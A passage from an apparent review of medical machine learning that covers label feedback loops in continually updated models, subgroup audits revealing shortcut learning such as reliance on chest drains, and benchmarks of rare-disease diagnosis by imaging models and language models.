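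Some cases never get a confirmed label because the patient is never tested. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) explains that when only some patients have a test, a model may look better on them than it is on everyone. Suppose 50 patients have a condition and the model flags 15 of them. Doctors biopsy those 15 and five others. The records then show 20 cases, of which the model caught 15, so its sensitivity appears to be 75% when it is actually 30%. The 30 patients who had no biopsy are left out of the measurement, and they may enter the next update as examples of some other disease.

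### When the model's errors become its training data

A missed case can therefore make the next miss more likely. Suppose the hospital flags only films that score above 10%, so it does not flag one that scores 2.4%. The doctor treats the patient for heart failure and records that diagnosis, and the film goes into the next update as a negative example.

The 2.4% estimate came from the original training set, which had five cases with the relevant findings and 200 lookalikes. If the hospital mislabels every later case in this way and the company retrains on all the data, the estimate falls below 1% after about six years. Even a hospital that lowered its threshold to 1% would then no longer send such patients for a scan, although a locked model would still estimate their risk at 2.4%.

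The more hospitals pool their cases, the more they gain from correct labels, but the faster wrong labels do harm. If 20 hospitals made the same mistake, the estimate would fall below 1% in under four months. In the long run, it stays above 1% only if at least 40% of new cases get the right label.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a similar feedback loop with records of 31,269 intensive-care patients. In their scenario, a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors switch to palliative care, the patient dies, and the record appears to confirm the prediction. A model updated every year did much better than one locked in 1997 when the simulation left out this feedback, but worse when the feedback was included.

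False alarms rose fastest when the model took a single training step on only the latest data, and more slowly when it also used the original training set. In one simulation, the AUC stayed stable while the false-alarm rate climbed, so a hospital watching only the AUC would have missed the increase.

These simulations concern false alarms because, according to the 2020 paper, missing a dying patient in intensive care does not change the recorded outcome. But a missed diagnosis can change the record, and *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) states that the same results hold if misses corrupt the labels. Its main analysis assumes the worst case, in which every such error corrupts a label. In the 2020 paper, the effect was much weaker when doctors were sceptical of the model, but doctors may be less likely to question a model's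 reading of a disease they have never seen.

Useful predictions can also corrupt later training data. CHARTwatch, a system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, warns staff when a patient on a ward is likely to deteriorate. If staff act and the patient recovers, the correct warning looks like a false alarm in the data. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) used estimates of how often this happens to calculate that each retraining would lower AUC by less than 2%, though the losses add up. Excluding patients who had a warning but no bad outcome from the retraining data may reduce the damage. Confirmed diagnoses are less vulnerable to this problem, because treating a disease such as alveolar proteinosis does not remove the diagnosis from the record.

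Models that write reports can corrupt records more directly. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient with a subtle collapsed lung whose AI-assisted reports repeatedly read "no acute findings". Later models learn from those reports. In one experiment, the researchers trained a language model on 216,307 real radiology reports, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the fourth generation, masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sample of generated reports, leaving mostly pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and enlarged hearts.

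Each generation started from the same original model, so the training data caused the loss, not catastrophic forgetting. No hospital would train only on machine-written reports, and He and colleagues found that mixing in real data and filtering for quality preserved much more of the variety. The experiment still shows which findings disappear first.

### Small losses that pass every test

A model can get worse over a series of updates even if its maker tests each one before release. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this *bio-creep*, a term from drug trials. If each new drug only has to be almost as good as the last one, a series of successful trials can end with a drug that is clearly worse than the first.

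In the simulation, each proposed update lowered either sensitivity or specificity (the share of patients without the condition whom the model correctly leaves unflagged) by 2.5 percentage points and raised the other by 1.25. The measure that fell alternated, so both slowly got worse. The test allowed a drop of up to five points in one measure if the other improved. When the test compared each update only with the last approved version, sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715 after about nine approved updates. When updates had to pass against every earlier approved version, sensitivity ended at 0.778.

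The stricter rule depends on fairly stable conditions. In another simulation, the ranking of old and new models kept reversing over time, and updating under this rule gave an average sensitivity of 0.687, compared with 0.712 for the locked model. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) confirms that such guarantees fail when the data shift, and develops tests that account for these shifts.

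Even when conditions are stable, an update can pass a check on overall sensitivity after losing the ability to detect a rare disease. An update that stops detecting the lung condition lowers overall sensitivity by at most 0.1 points, so a five-point margin would let a single update lose 50 such diseases completely. Comparing the update with every earlier version does not help if overall sensitivity is the only measure. The maker has to keep a separate set of rare cases and check whether the updated model still detects them.

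### A system that learns only from familiar images

One way to make updates safer is to select what the model learns from. In *Robust by Design*, Daouk, Becker and colleagues (2026) built such a system for kidney biopsies from patients with lupus. Their model classifies images of glomeruli, the kidney's tiny filters, by whether they show a "proliferative" form of the disease, a distinction that affects treatment.

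The system accepts a new image only if it resembles the training images on three measures and the model is confident in its prediction. Each similarity cutoff is set so that a fifth of the training images would fail it. An accepted image enters the training set with the model's prediction as its label. The system then retrains the model and keeps the new version if no performance measure has dropped by more than 5% of its previous value.

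If the image of an unusual case looks unusual, this system rejects it and the model learns nothing from it. If the image looks ordinary, as alveolar proteinosis can look like heart failure, the model may confidently mislabel it, and the system then adds it to the training set with that label. Daouk and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may reject unusual cases and suggest adding a way to learn from them, perhaps with human review. Reviewing the rejected images would still miss unusual cases that look ordinary.

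The model also learns very little from the accepted images, which is the main reason the system is stable. When the model is 99% sure of an answer and then trains on that answer as the label, the gap between its prediction and the label, which drives learning, is only 0.01.

Its own test results show the problem with wide margins. The researchers retrained the model five times, each time adding a single image. The AUC barely changed, but sensitivity fell every time, by 2.5% to 4.4% of its original value, which is equivalent to detecting 154 to 157 of about 257 proliferative test images instead of 161. All five versions passed the 5% check. One extra image among thousands is unlikely to have caused these drops, and chance differences between training runs may partly explain them. But if each update were compared only with the last, ten successive losses of 4% would each pass the check and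 together reduce sensitivity from 63% to about 42%.

### Learning kinds of error instead of rare diseases

Zhu proposes that a system could learn how clinicians correct each kind of error it makes, then apply what it learns to diseases it has never seen. A hospital may see a given rare presentation only once or twice, so a system is unlikely to learn what each one looks like. But "failure modes are far fewer than diseases". A model that outlines organs and lesions, for example, might repeatedly include part of a bright neighbouring structure or outline a thin vessel as separate pieces, whatever disease the patient has.

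Grouping errors by kind instead of by disease could give the system more examples per group. Suppose a hospital sees 200 conditions as rare as the lung condition, with 500 films a year among them. If the model makes errors on 300 of those films and the errors fall evenly into six kinds, the system gets 50 examples of each kind a year, compared with an average of 2.5 films of each disease.

How well this works depends on whether errors of the same kind need the same correction. In outlining, they often might. An outline that has spilled into a neighbouring structure needs to be pulled back, almost regardless of the disease. Diagnosis is different because the correct answer depends on the disease. A model that has wrongly attributed haziness to heart failure in several diseases might learn to lower its confidence or abstain, but this would not teach it to recognise alveolar proteinosis in the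 next patient. Zhu limits the proposal to outlining and explicitly excludes diagnosis.

The proposal also limits which corrections the system may share. A correction affects everyone's results only after several clinicians have made it independently. A correction that only one clinician makes repeatedly stays in that person's profile, and the system discards one that occurs only once. This prevents careless mistakes from spreading, but it also blocks corrections from a lung specialist who is the only one to recognise a rare disease. Zhu accepts this tradeoff for the sake of safety.

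No data yet show whether the approach works. Zhu says the central idea would fail if corrections helped only on cases that looked like earlier ones, or if the benefit disappeared once several clinicians had to agree. A fair test would collect corrections on one set of diseases and measure errors on another. It would also have to check the premise, since kinds of error may also have a long tail, with a few common ones and many that appear once.

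### The best case for continual learning

A locked model does not learn from its mistakes. If it misses the lung condition because of an accidental cue, it will keep missing it in patients with the same appearance for as long as hospitals use the model. Across 20 hospitals, that could affect up to 50 patients a year. A radiologist's correction does not change the model, so it helps later patients only if the radiologist remembers the error.

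The case is even stronger for a new disease that spreads, as COVID-19 did. If it appears on one film in 100, a single hospital sees about 10 cases a week, as many as it would see of the lung condition in four years. A model that updates weekly could start to learn the disease months before the next yearly version. Someone would still have to add the disease to the model's list of possible answers.

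Feng and colleagues simulated something close to this best case. They started with a model trained on only 20 patients and retrained it as more data arrived. The locked version stayed at a sensitivity of 0.574, while the updated versions reached about 0.95. Approving every update without testing gave the highest average sensitivity over the whole period (0.922, compared with 0.825 under the strictest rules) because improvements took effect sooner. This result depends on a weak starting model, a steady supply of correct labels and a population that does not change.

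Learning after deployment can also help with established diseases when practice or equipment changes. Feng and colleagues cite a model that predicted which emergency patients would need admission. Its performance fell when COVID-19 changed patients' breathing rates and how they arrived at hospital. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) warn that models can degrade substantially as their training data become outdated, but that updates also carry risks.

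After such a shift, a model's accuracy may recover last on rare diseases. If a hospital replaces its X-ray machines, an updated model will soon have thousands of new films of pneumonia, but all its films of the rare lung condition may still come from the old machines. The model could then learn to treat a film from a new machine as evidence against the condition, even if it is retrained on all the old data.

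The table lists the failures that follow from these arguments, assuming that the maker retrains the versioned model on all old and new films and that the continually learning model trains mainly on new ones.

| | Locked | Versioned | Continually learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First encounter with a rare case | Likely miss if the training set had few or no examples | Same as locked | Same as locked |
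| Later encounters | Repeats the miss | Repeats it until the next version, which may improve if new cases have correct labels | May improve sooner, or get worse if earlier misses became negative examples |
| After a long gap without cases | No change | Little change, because the old cases stay in the training set | May have forgotten the disease |
| After a shift in equipment or practice | Errors may rise and persist | Errors may persist until the next version, and longer for rare diseases | Common diseases recover first; rare ones may get worse |
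| Reproducing an error | Easy, apart from models whose answers vary between runs | Easy if the maker keeps every version | Difficult without a copy of the parameters from that day |
| Detecting an error | Slow at one hospital, but all hospitals can pool errors from the same model | Possible before release if the tests include enough rare cases | Hardest, because the model may change between one case and the next |

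## Audits of trained models: strong averages, weak subgroups

In theory, a trained model can do badly on some kinds of patients while its average performance stays high. An audit checks whether a finished model does this. The auditor needs cases with known answers and the model's output for each, so a hospital can audit a commercial product without seeing its code or training data.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term *hidden stratification* for poor performance on an unlabelled subgroup, concealed by a good average. Broad medical labels make this likely. "Lung cancer", for example, covers solid and partly solid tumours, both in the centre of the lung and at its edge. The researchers tried three ways of finding weak subgroups: labelling them in advance, reviewing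 the model's errors, and clustering the cases with an algorithm.

### Labelling subgroups in advance

A radiologist can list the kinds of case that matter and label them in the test set, which is much less work than relabelling the training set. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. The model had an AUC of 0.994 and a sensitivity of 98.1% on 643 fractures. Its sensitivity was only 91.1% for the 81 cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% for the 38 subtle ones. These figures imply that it missed about 12 fractures and that about seven of them were cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of the total.

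Models sometimes perform well on small subgroups. In the hip study, sensitivity was 95.7% for the smallest group, 29 fractures just below the hip joint, which was higher than for the cervical group. The contrast was greater for a model trained on a public collection of limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". Its AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for films showing metal hardware (11% of the abnormal films) and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease (43%).

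Metal is easy to see on an X-ray, while degenerative disease can be subtle. The labels were also worse for degenerative disease. A radiologist rechecked the films and found that only 60% of those with degenerative disease had been labelled "abnormal", so the model had probably trained on many diseased examples labelled "normal". The researchers doubted that this weakness would harm patients, because degenerative disease is rarely a significant or unexpected finding.

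### Reviewing the model's errors

To find a subgroup that nobody thought to label in advance, an auditor can look through the model's errors for something they have in common. In the 2019 study, a radiologist did this for a model that detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set. The model's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

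The model had learned to use chest drains, a treatment for pneumothorax, as a shortcut for detecting the condition, so it did worst on untreated patients, who are in the most danger. The overall AUC of 0.87 mostly reflected performance on patients already receiving treatment, because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain.

Error review also revealed a weakness in the Adelaide hip-fracture model that the earlier labels had not revealed. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2022), Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues tested the model on 400 X-rays, half of them with fractures. Its AUC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. Results by age, sex and type of fracture showed nothing alarming. The radiologists had a higher AUC on only one type, subtle fractures (0.982 against 0.964), and there were only nine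 of those.

The model made ten errors on 400 X-rays, an error rate of 2.5%. A radiologist reviewed the errors and noticed that hips with abnormal bones or joints were overrepresented. A search of all 400 X-rays found six such hips, which had either Paget's disease, which deforms bone, or severe deformities of the ball of the joint. The model got three of the six wrong, an error rate of 50%.

Six cases are too few to measure the error rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 88%. If the ten errors had fallen at random, three or more would have landed on those six hips about once in 4,600 times. That figure overstates the evidence because the radiologist picked out the group after seeing the errors. The researchers present such findings as possible dangers to investigate. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out the audit procedure and advises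 confirming any weak subgroup in a larger sample.

The model also missed a badly displaced fracture, which a doctor would consider easy to see. Yet its AUC was 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures. That is possible because a fracture can score higher than almost every healthy hip and still fall below the threshold for being flagged.

The same problem was much larger at Stanford University Medical Center in California. The AUC was still 0.980, but at the original threshold of 0.62 the model missed ten of 40 fractures, which lowered its sensitivity from 95.5% to 75.0%. Lowering the threshold to 0.0001 raised sensitivity to about 97% but reduced specificity from 100% to 88%. The hospital could correct for this distribution shift by choosing its own threshold, but it would need local test cases to discover the problem.

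### Using an algorithm to find the groups

Reviewing errors takes a specialist's time, and the specialist may miss the pattern. Clustering can help. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped images for which a network computed similar numbers just before its final answer, then compared error rates between the groups. For pneumothorax, 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had a chest drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. An auditor looking at the two clusters could easily have spotted the difference.

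Clustering did not work for the limb X-rays, where hardware and degenerative disease were almost equally common in the high-error and low-error clusters. The procedure also considered only clusters of more than 100 images, so it could not have isolated the six abnormal hips.

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to expect clustering to work. If a network's internal representations of two subgroups are identical, it must perform equally well on both. A large difference in accuracy therefore means that the representations differ, and a clustering algorithm may be able to separate the subgroups.

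In experiments with GEORGE, a method for finding hidden subgroups, standard clustering often missed small groups even when they were well separated, and these were frequently the rare groups on which models did badly. GEORGE looks for smaller clusters within the larger ones and discards those that seem spurious. Retraining models to do better on the worst cluster reduced the error rate on the worst true subgroup by an average of 22% across four image collections, compared with 51% when the training used the correct subgroup labels.

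Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used clustering to audit a model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*. The model's accuracy was around 90% in most clusters but below 60% in some. Sorting the same films by 20 recorded attributes, including age, sex and other diseases, revealed no group with such low accuracy. The clusters did not match the recorded attributes well, so an auditor would still have to examine the films to learn what the affected patients had in common.

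Their most extreme result was a skin-cancer model's 5% accuracy on a cluster of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions. The model must have wrongly flagged at least 680 of the benign ones. The method may have contributed to this result, because it groups images partly by the model's own predictions. When cancer is rare, a cluster of lesions that the model has flagged will consist mostly of false alarms, even if the lesions have little else in common.

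Overlapping attributes can also mislead an auditor. If a model does badly on older patients, for example, the cause may be a finding that is more common in old age. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (2025) accounted for such overlaps in an audit of models that classify areas of mammograms. Architectural distortion, in which breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, raised the risk of a miss even after the researchers adjusted for breast density, race and age. Neither race nor density was significantly associated with misses.

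### Auditing without patient information

Images often reach a hospital's AI system without the patient's age or sex or the type of scanner. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) developed CAPRA, a method that estimates this missing information from the image itself. CAPRA corrects its estimated probabilities using a small set of images for which the auditor has the true information. Unlike methods that produce unnamed clusters, it can then group the remaining images under names a clinician can understand, such as "age 55 to 64" or "fair image quality".

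The researchers measured gaps in balanced accuracy, which gives each diagnosis equal weight however common it is. On photographs of the retina, the largest gap was 18.2 percentage points, between age groups. On skin images, it was 50.3 points, between lesions on different parts of the body.

CAPRA's estimated groups are less reliable for measuring the size of a gap. In a separate comparison, the gap between its estimated groups was too large for retinal photographs (19.0 points, against a true gap of 4.9) and chest X-rays (22.5 against 6.3), and too small for skin images (10.8 against 33.4). An auditor could use CAPRA to decide which patients to check, but would need those patients' real records to measure the gap.

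The method also works only with attributes chosen beforehand, and it filters out very small groups. One analysis required at least 20 cases per group. The method would not have found the weakness on abnormal hips unless someone had listed bone disease as an attribute and collected more than six examples.

### Do newer models still show the pattern?

The 2019 pneumothorax model was an older type of network trained on one public collection. Newer models are often pretrained on far more images, sometimes paired with radiologists' reports, but many still perform better when a drain is present.

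Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested eight pretrained models on pneumothorax. When they kept each model's representation fixed and trained only a new last layer, the best model, Ark+, had an overall AUC of 0.964. The researchers then looked separately at the smallest pneumothoraces, 457 with a chest tube and 138 without. One model, MedImageInsight, had a sensitivity of 96.7% on those with a tube, but none of the eight models did better than guessing on those without one.

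Retraining the whole network helped, but sensitivity on films without a tube reached only 72.0% for MedImageInsight and 58.6% for Ark+. Despite pretraining, the models learned to use the tube as a shortcut from the training data, where about 74% of films with pneumothorax showed a tube, compared with 11% of films without pneumothorax.

*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models trained on images and text, without training them further. Five detected pneumothorax better in patients with chest drains than in those without, scoring 0.09 to 0.30 higher on an adjusted measure of how well a model finds true cases without raising false alarms. The exception, CXR-CLIP, was no safer, since its AUC for pneumothorax on another dataset was 0.45, slightly worse than chance.

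A later study of MedCLIP, one of these six models, found a much smaller gap. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained new last layers for the model and measured an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without (*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*).

This does not show that MedCLIP ignores drains. The researchers also sorted the films without pneumothorax by whether they showed a drain. If each AUC compares only films with the same drain status, a drain cannot help the model tell which films show pneumothorax, and even a model that relies heavily on drains could show a small gap. The sorting was also unreliable, because another model had labeled the films without pneumothorax for drains. The researchers inspected five images and found drains in three labeled "no drain".

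Other newer systems also miss many small pneumothoraces. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (2026) tested software on X-rays of patients lying on their backs and checked the results against CT scans. Sensitivity was 97.4% for large pneumothoraces but 44.9% for small ones. *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-5 for Detecting Pediatric Pneumothorax on Chest Radiographs* (2026) found a similar difference in a general-purpose model, with a sensitivity of 75–79% for large pneumothoraces in children and 18–22% for small ones. Small pneumothoraces are harder for anyone to see, so these gaps do not necessarily come from a shortage of training examples. Even so, overall sensitivity is a poor guide to the chance of catching a subtle case.

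### Groups that an audit cannot find

An audit can show that a model fails on a group only if the test data include that group. The hip-fracture study excluded X-rays with metal implants, which removed 18,981 of the 69,344 hip images from Adelaide. Its audit therefore gives no information about fractures in patients with these implants, who are not rare.

Very rare diseases are often absent from test sets by chance. If alveolar proteinosis appears on one chest film in 10,000, a random test set of 400 films has only a 4% chance of containing a case. Even if the set contained one case and the model missed it, the auditor couldn't identify a pattern, because the miss could be an isolated error.

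For an audit to catch an error on a rare disease, someone also has to recognise the disease. A chest X-ray showing alveolar proteinosis may be wrongly recorded as heart failure. If the model also answers "heart failure", the audit counts the answer as correct, and a review of the model's errors will miss the case. Clustering might place the X-ray in an unusual group, but an auditor would still need to question the recorded diagnosis.

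A known weakness may get little attention if it rarely causes problems. Liu, Glocker and colleagues recommend ranking risks by a number that combines factors such as severity and frequency. The hip-fracture audit scored both from 1 to 4, with a frequency of 1 for problems that occur at most once in six months. If an auditor multiplies the two scores, a fatal error at that frequency ranks the same as a trivial one that happens several times a day. Liu, Glocker and colleagues warn against using the number to measure safety or setting a cutoff for acceptable risk.

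A hospital that knows its locked hip-fracture model is unreliable for patients with Paget's disease can send their X-rays to a radiologist for as long as it uses the model. If the model changes, the hospital has to test it again, and at six abnormal hips per 400 X-rays, it might not have enough new cases to do so.

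## Benchmarks of rare and unseen conditions

A hospital's records usually contain too few cases of a rare disease for an audit to reveal a pattern. Benchmark builders therefore collect cases of uncommon conditions from large image archives, published case reports or specialists' files. Nearly all the models they have tested are locked, so the results show how well a locked model performs on conditions that were rare or absent in its training data, but don't compare it with a model that keeps learning.

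### Chest X-rays with some findings withheld

CXR-LT is a series of public competitions on chest X-rays (the "LT" stands for "long-tailed"). *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the third round, which ended in February 2026. Teams trained their models on 142,928 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, using labels that software extracted from the radiologists' reports.

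The first task was to detect 30 known findings on another 1,400 PadChest films, whose labels radiologists had checked. The second was to detect six findings whose labels the organisers withheld from training: scoliosis (a curved spine), bulla (a large air pocket in the lung), goitre (an enlarged thyroid), adenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes), osteopenia (thin bone) and infarction (tissue killed by a loss of blood supply). It used 305 test films from PadChest and 79 from the US National Institutes of Health.

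The organisers ranked teams by *mean average precision*. For each finding, they sorted the test films by the model's score, from highest to lowest. At each film that showed the finding, they calculated the share of films up to and including that one that showed it, then averaged those shares. Suppose two of 1,400 films show a finding and the model ranks them 10th and 20th. The AUC looks excellent at 0.99, but the average precision is only 0.10 because 18 of the top 20 films do not show the finding.

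Averaging the 30 results gives each finding equal weight, however few films show it. If the organisers had pooled all the findings instead, missing the rare ones would barely have lowered a model's score. The drawback is that a finding with one or two test films can move the final score as much as a finding with hundreds.

The winning team scored 0.585 on the known findings and 0.432 on the withheld ones, with AUCs of 0.926 and 0.807. The runner-up scored 0.483 and 0.311. At a fixed threshold, the winner's average sensitivity was 30% for known findings and 10% for withheld ones. Another team reached 51% on the known findings despite ranking films less well, so the winner's low sensitivity was partly due to the threshold. Many of the other entrants had learned little. *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) lists four teams in the top ten of the first task with AUCs at chance level.

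### How much worse the models did on rare findings

Dong and colleagues report that performance fell as findings became rarer, but the winner scored highest on the rarest findings. The runner-up's scores fell from 0.736 for common findings (above 10% of films) to 0.489 for those between 1% and 10%, 0.455 for those between 0.1% and 1%, and 0.328 for the rarest. The winner scored 0.734, 0.484 and 0.468 on the first three groups and 0.826 on the rarest.

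The scores for individual findings suggest why. The rarest group apparently consisted of six findings, including hydropneumothorax (air and fluid around the lung). The six leading teams scored 1.000, 0.167, 0.013, 0.009, 0.008 and 0.003 on hydropneumothorax. These scores would be expected if only one test film showed it and one team ranked that film first, another ranked it sixth and the rest ranked it far down the list. The six findings account for about 97% of the winner's lead over the runner-up. On the other 24, the two teams averaged 0.525 and 0.522. The winner may have been better at very rare findings, but the test contained too few cases to establish this.

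Factors other than rarity also made some findings hard. Metal was easy to identify, as in the audit of limb X-rays. The winner scored 0.965 on medical devices and 0.899 on the wires left by chest surgery, but 0.129 on masses, which can be cancerous.

The 2024 round gives more reliable evidence on rare findings because its test set was much larger. *CXR-LT 2024* (Lin, Holste and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning team, tested on 78,946 films from a US hospital, scored 0.567 for common findings, 0.263 for those with a frequency between 1% and 10%, and 0.136 for those below 1%. This team had generated 100 artificial films for each rare disease. Another team, which instead gave rare findings more weight in training, also scored 0.136 on them.

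Some of that drop would occur even if a model learned every finding equally well. Suppose a model flags 90% of the films that show a finding and 1% of those that do not. If 10% of films show the finding, 91% of the flags are correct, but if only 0.1% do, 8% are correct. Low base rates, which also produced the 2.4% estimate, therefore reduce average precision for rare findings, so a low score alone does not show that the model failed to learn the finding.

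### How unseen the withheld findings were

The gap between 0.585 and 0.432 is hard to interpret because the two tasks have different chance levels. A model that ranks films at random gets an average precision roughly equal to the share of films that show the finding. Teams near chance scored about 0.06 on the known findings and about 0.17 on the withheld ones. The second score is higher mainly because 71% of the test films showed scoliosis.

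| Withheld finding | Share of test films | Winner's average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Scoliosis | 71% | 0.878 |
| Bulla | 9% | 0.640 |
| Goitre | 9% | 0.617 |
| Adenopathy | 7% | 0.305 |
| Osteopenia | 4% | 0.127 |
| Infarction | 0.8% | 0.023 |

The winner did far better than chance on bulla and goitre, but its high score on scoliosis is less impressive than it looks, and its result on infarction is based on three films. Every film in the test showed at least one of the six findings, so the task was to tell the findings apart, which is easier than picking out a bulla among a day's ordinary films.

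The findings were probably not new to the winning model either. It was a vision-language model, which learns from X-rays paired with reports and can measure how well an X-ray matches a phrase such as "scoliosis". The team started from a model trained on MIMIC-CXR, a large US collection, and Lin and colleagues had found five of the six findings (all but goitre) in that collection's reports. The rules barred training on labelled examples of the six but allowed general medical models such as this one. The result therefore shows that a model can recognise a finding without labels for it, but it is weaker evidence that a model could recognise a disease no radiologist had yet described.

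The best score on withheld findings rose from 0.129 in 2024 to 0.432 in the later round, but this rise does not measure progress. Dong and colleagues describe the 2024 findings as carried over, but only bulla, osteopenia and scoliosis were withheld in both rounds. The 2024 test also used the full set of 78,946 films, most of which would have shown none of the withheld findings.

### Language models and rare diseases

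In most benchmarks of language models, the model reads a written description of a patient and returns a ranked list of diagnoses. *Top-1 accuracy* is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis comes first. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 15 eligible studies, published up to February 2026, that cover 39,529 cases. The pooled top-1 accuracy was 43.3% (95% confidence interval, 35.1% to 51.6%).

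The results behind that average range from 19% to 82%. Nearly all of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, and the choice of benchmark seems to matter more than the choice of model. Pooled accuracy was 52.0% on RareBench and 21.7% on Phenopacket Store. Diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million make up about 29% of RareBench and 53% of Phenopacket Store. A third collection has about the same share of these diseases as RareBench, but models working without extra tools got only 16–20% of its cases right, compared with 32–46% on RareBench. This third collection has one case per disease, taken from individual case reports, while RareBench often has several per disease.

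Nguyen and colleagues rated every result at high risk of bias. Their most common concern, for 18 of the 19 pooled results, was *leakage*, meaning that the model may have trained on the test cases. Many benchmarks draw on published case reports, and language models train on much of the published literature, so a model trained on a report may be recalling the answer. The reviewers also ask for disease-level holdouts, in which the test includes diseases absent from the training cases. Most of the models in the review were versions of GPT-4 or its contemporaries, so the 43% is an outdated estimate of what current models can do.

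Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) come close to a disease-level holdout in *RareDxR1*. They trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on rare-disease facts and worked diagnoses of published cases, then grouped 1,025 test cases by how many training cases each disease had. Top-1 accuracy was 69.2% for diseases with at least 19 training cases, 43.4% for those with one to 18, and 28.8% for those with none.

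DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model without this extra training, showed the same pattern, with 51.3%, 41.0% and 19.2%, so training cases are evidently not the only cause. Diseases with few published cases may also be harder because less has been written about them. The extra training appears to have helped most where cases were plentiful.

Jiang and colleagues argue that RareDxR1 can diagnose a disease even when the model's training data included no patients with that disease. The evidence is thin, since only 52 test cases involved such diseases, and 15 correct diagnoses are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 18% to 42%. The model was also trained on definitions and typical features from disease databases, so its training data may well have included descriptions of these diseases.

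The gain from training was also smaller on patients from a different source. On the published cases, RareDxR1 scored 23 percentage points higher than the original Qwen3 (55.5% against 32.7%). On 590 cases from US hospital records, it scored 9 points higher (49.0% against 40.3%).

### Where models do well

Some newer results are much better than the pooled 43%. *RareLens* (2026) describes a system that beat 11 other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 8,567 cases. Its first five suggestions included the right diagnosis in 79.6% of cases at the first visit and in 96.1% once test results were available. It also put the right disease first in 15% of the cases that at least ten of the other models missed.

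*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested general-purpose models on 40 rare bone and joint diseases. ChatGPT-5.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave the right main diagnosis for 36 of the 40, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so for 27. In *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, four models did well on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease but much worse on a rare disease, even with complete information. That study included only one common and one rare disease, so it cannot show whether the models did worse because the second disease was rare or because it was harder to diagnose for other reasons.

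The most useful evidence about doctors comes from Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*. Their model, RaDaR, was trained on 49,170 published cases and 104,666 artificial ones. They randomly assigned 84 physicians from 28 hospitals to diagnose five cases each using internet search, either alone or with RaDaR. Among the 76 who finished, accuracy was 21 percentage points higher with RaDaR.

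Chen and colleagues also ran RaDaR on the past records of 113 patients whom two Chinese hospitals had eventually diagnosed with a rare disease. In 61% of cases, the model listed the right disease at an earlier visit than the one where a doctor first recorded suspecting it. The average lead was 1.9 months. The model never listed the right disease in 13% of cases.

This comparison favours the model somewhat. RaDaR could name up to ten diseases at every visit, while a doctor who considers ten diseases rarely writes them all down. Every patient also had a rare disease, so a list full of rare diseases was not penalised. Even so, a correct suggestion two months early could be valuable if a doctor can check it easily. Leakage is a less likely explanation here because the test used hospital patients instead of published cases.

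### Looking up a disease the model has not learned

Retrieving documents could help a locked language model diagnose diseases missing from its training data, and the benchmarks offer partial evidence that it does.

*Multimodal integrated knowledge transfer to large language models through preference optimization* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. It compares three versions of a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B: the original, the original with retrieval, and one fine-tuned (trained further) on rare-disease cases with a method called MINT. The test used 5,980 artificial clinical notes, divided by whether the fine-tuning data had included the disease.

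| Version of the model | Top-1 accuracy, 72 diseases in the fine-tuning data | Top-1 accuracy, 396 diseases not in it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Original with retrieval | 26.5% | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuned with MINT | 47.6% | 7.0% |

Fine-tuning gave by far the best results on the diseases it covered, but made the model worse than the original on the rest. Wang and colleagues found that 95% of the other 396 diseases never appeared among the answers the model had learned to prefer or reject, so training had steered it towards other diseases. A maker who retrains a model to handle some rare diseases could make it worse on others, and a test limited to the diseases in the new data would show only the improvement.

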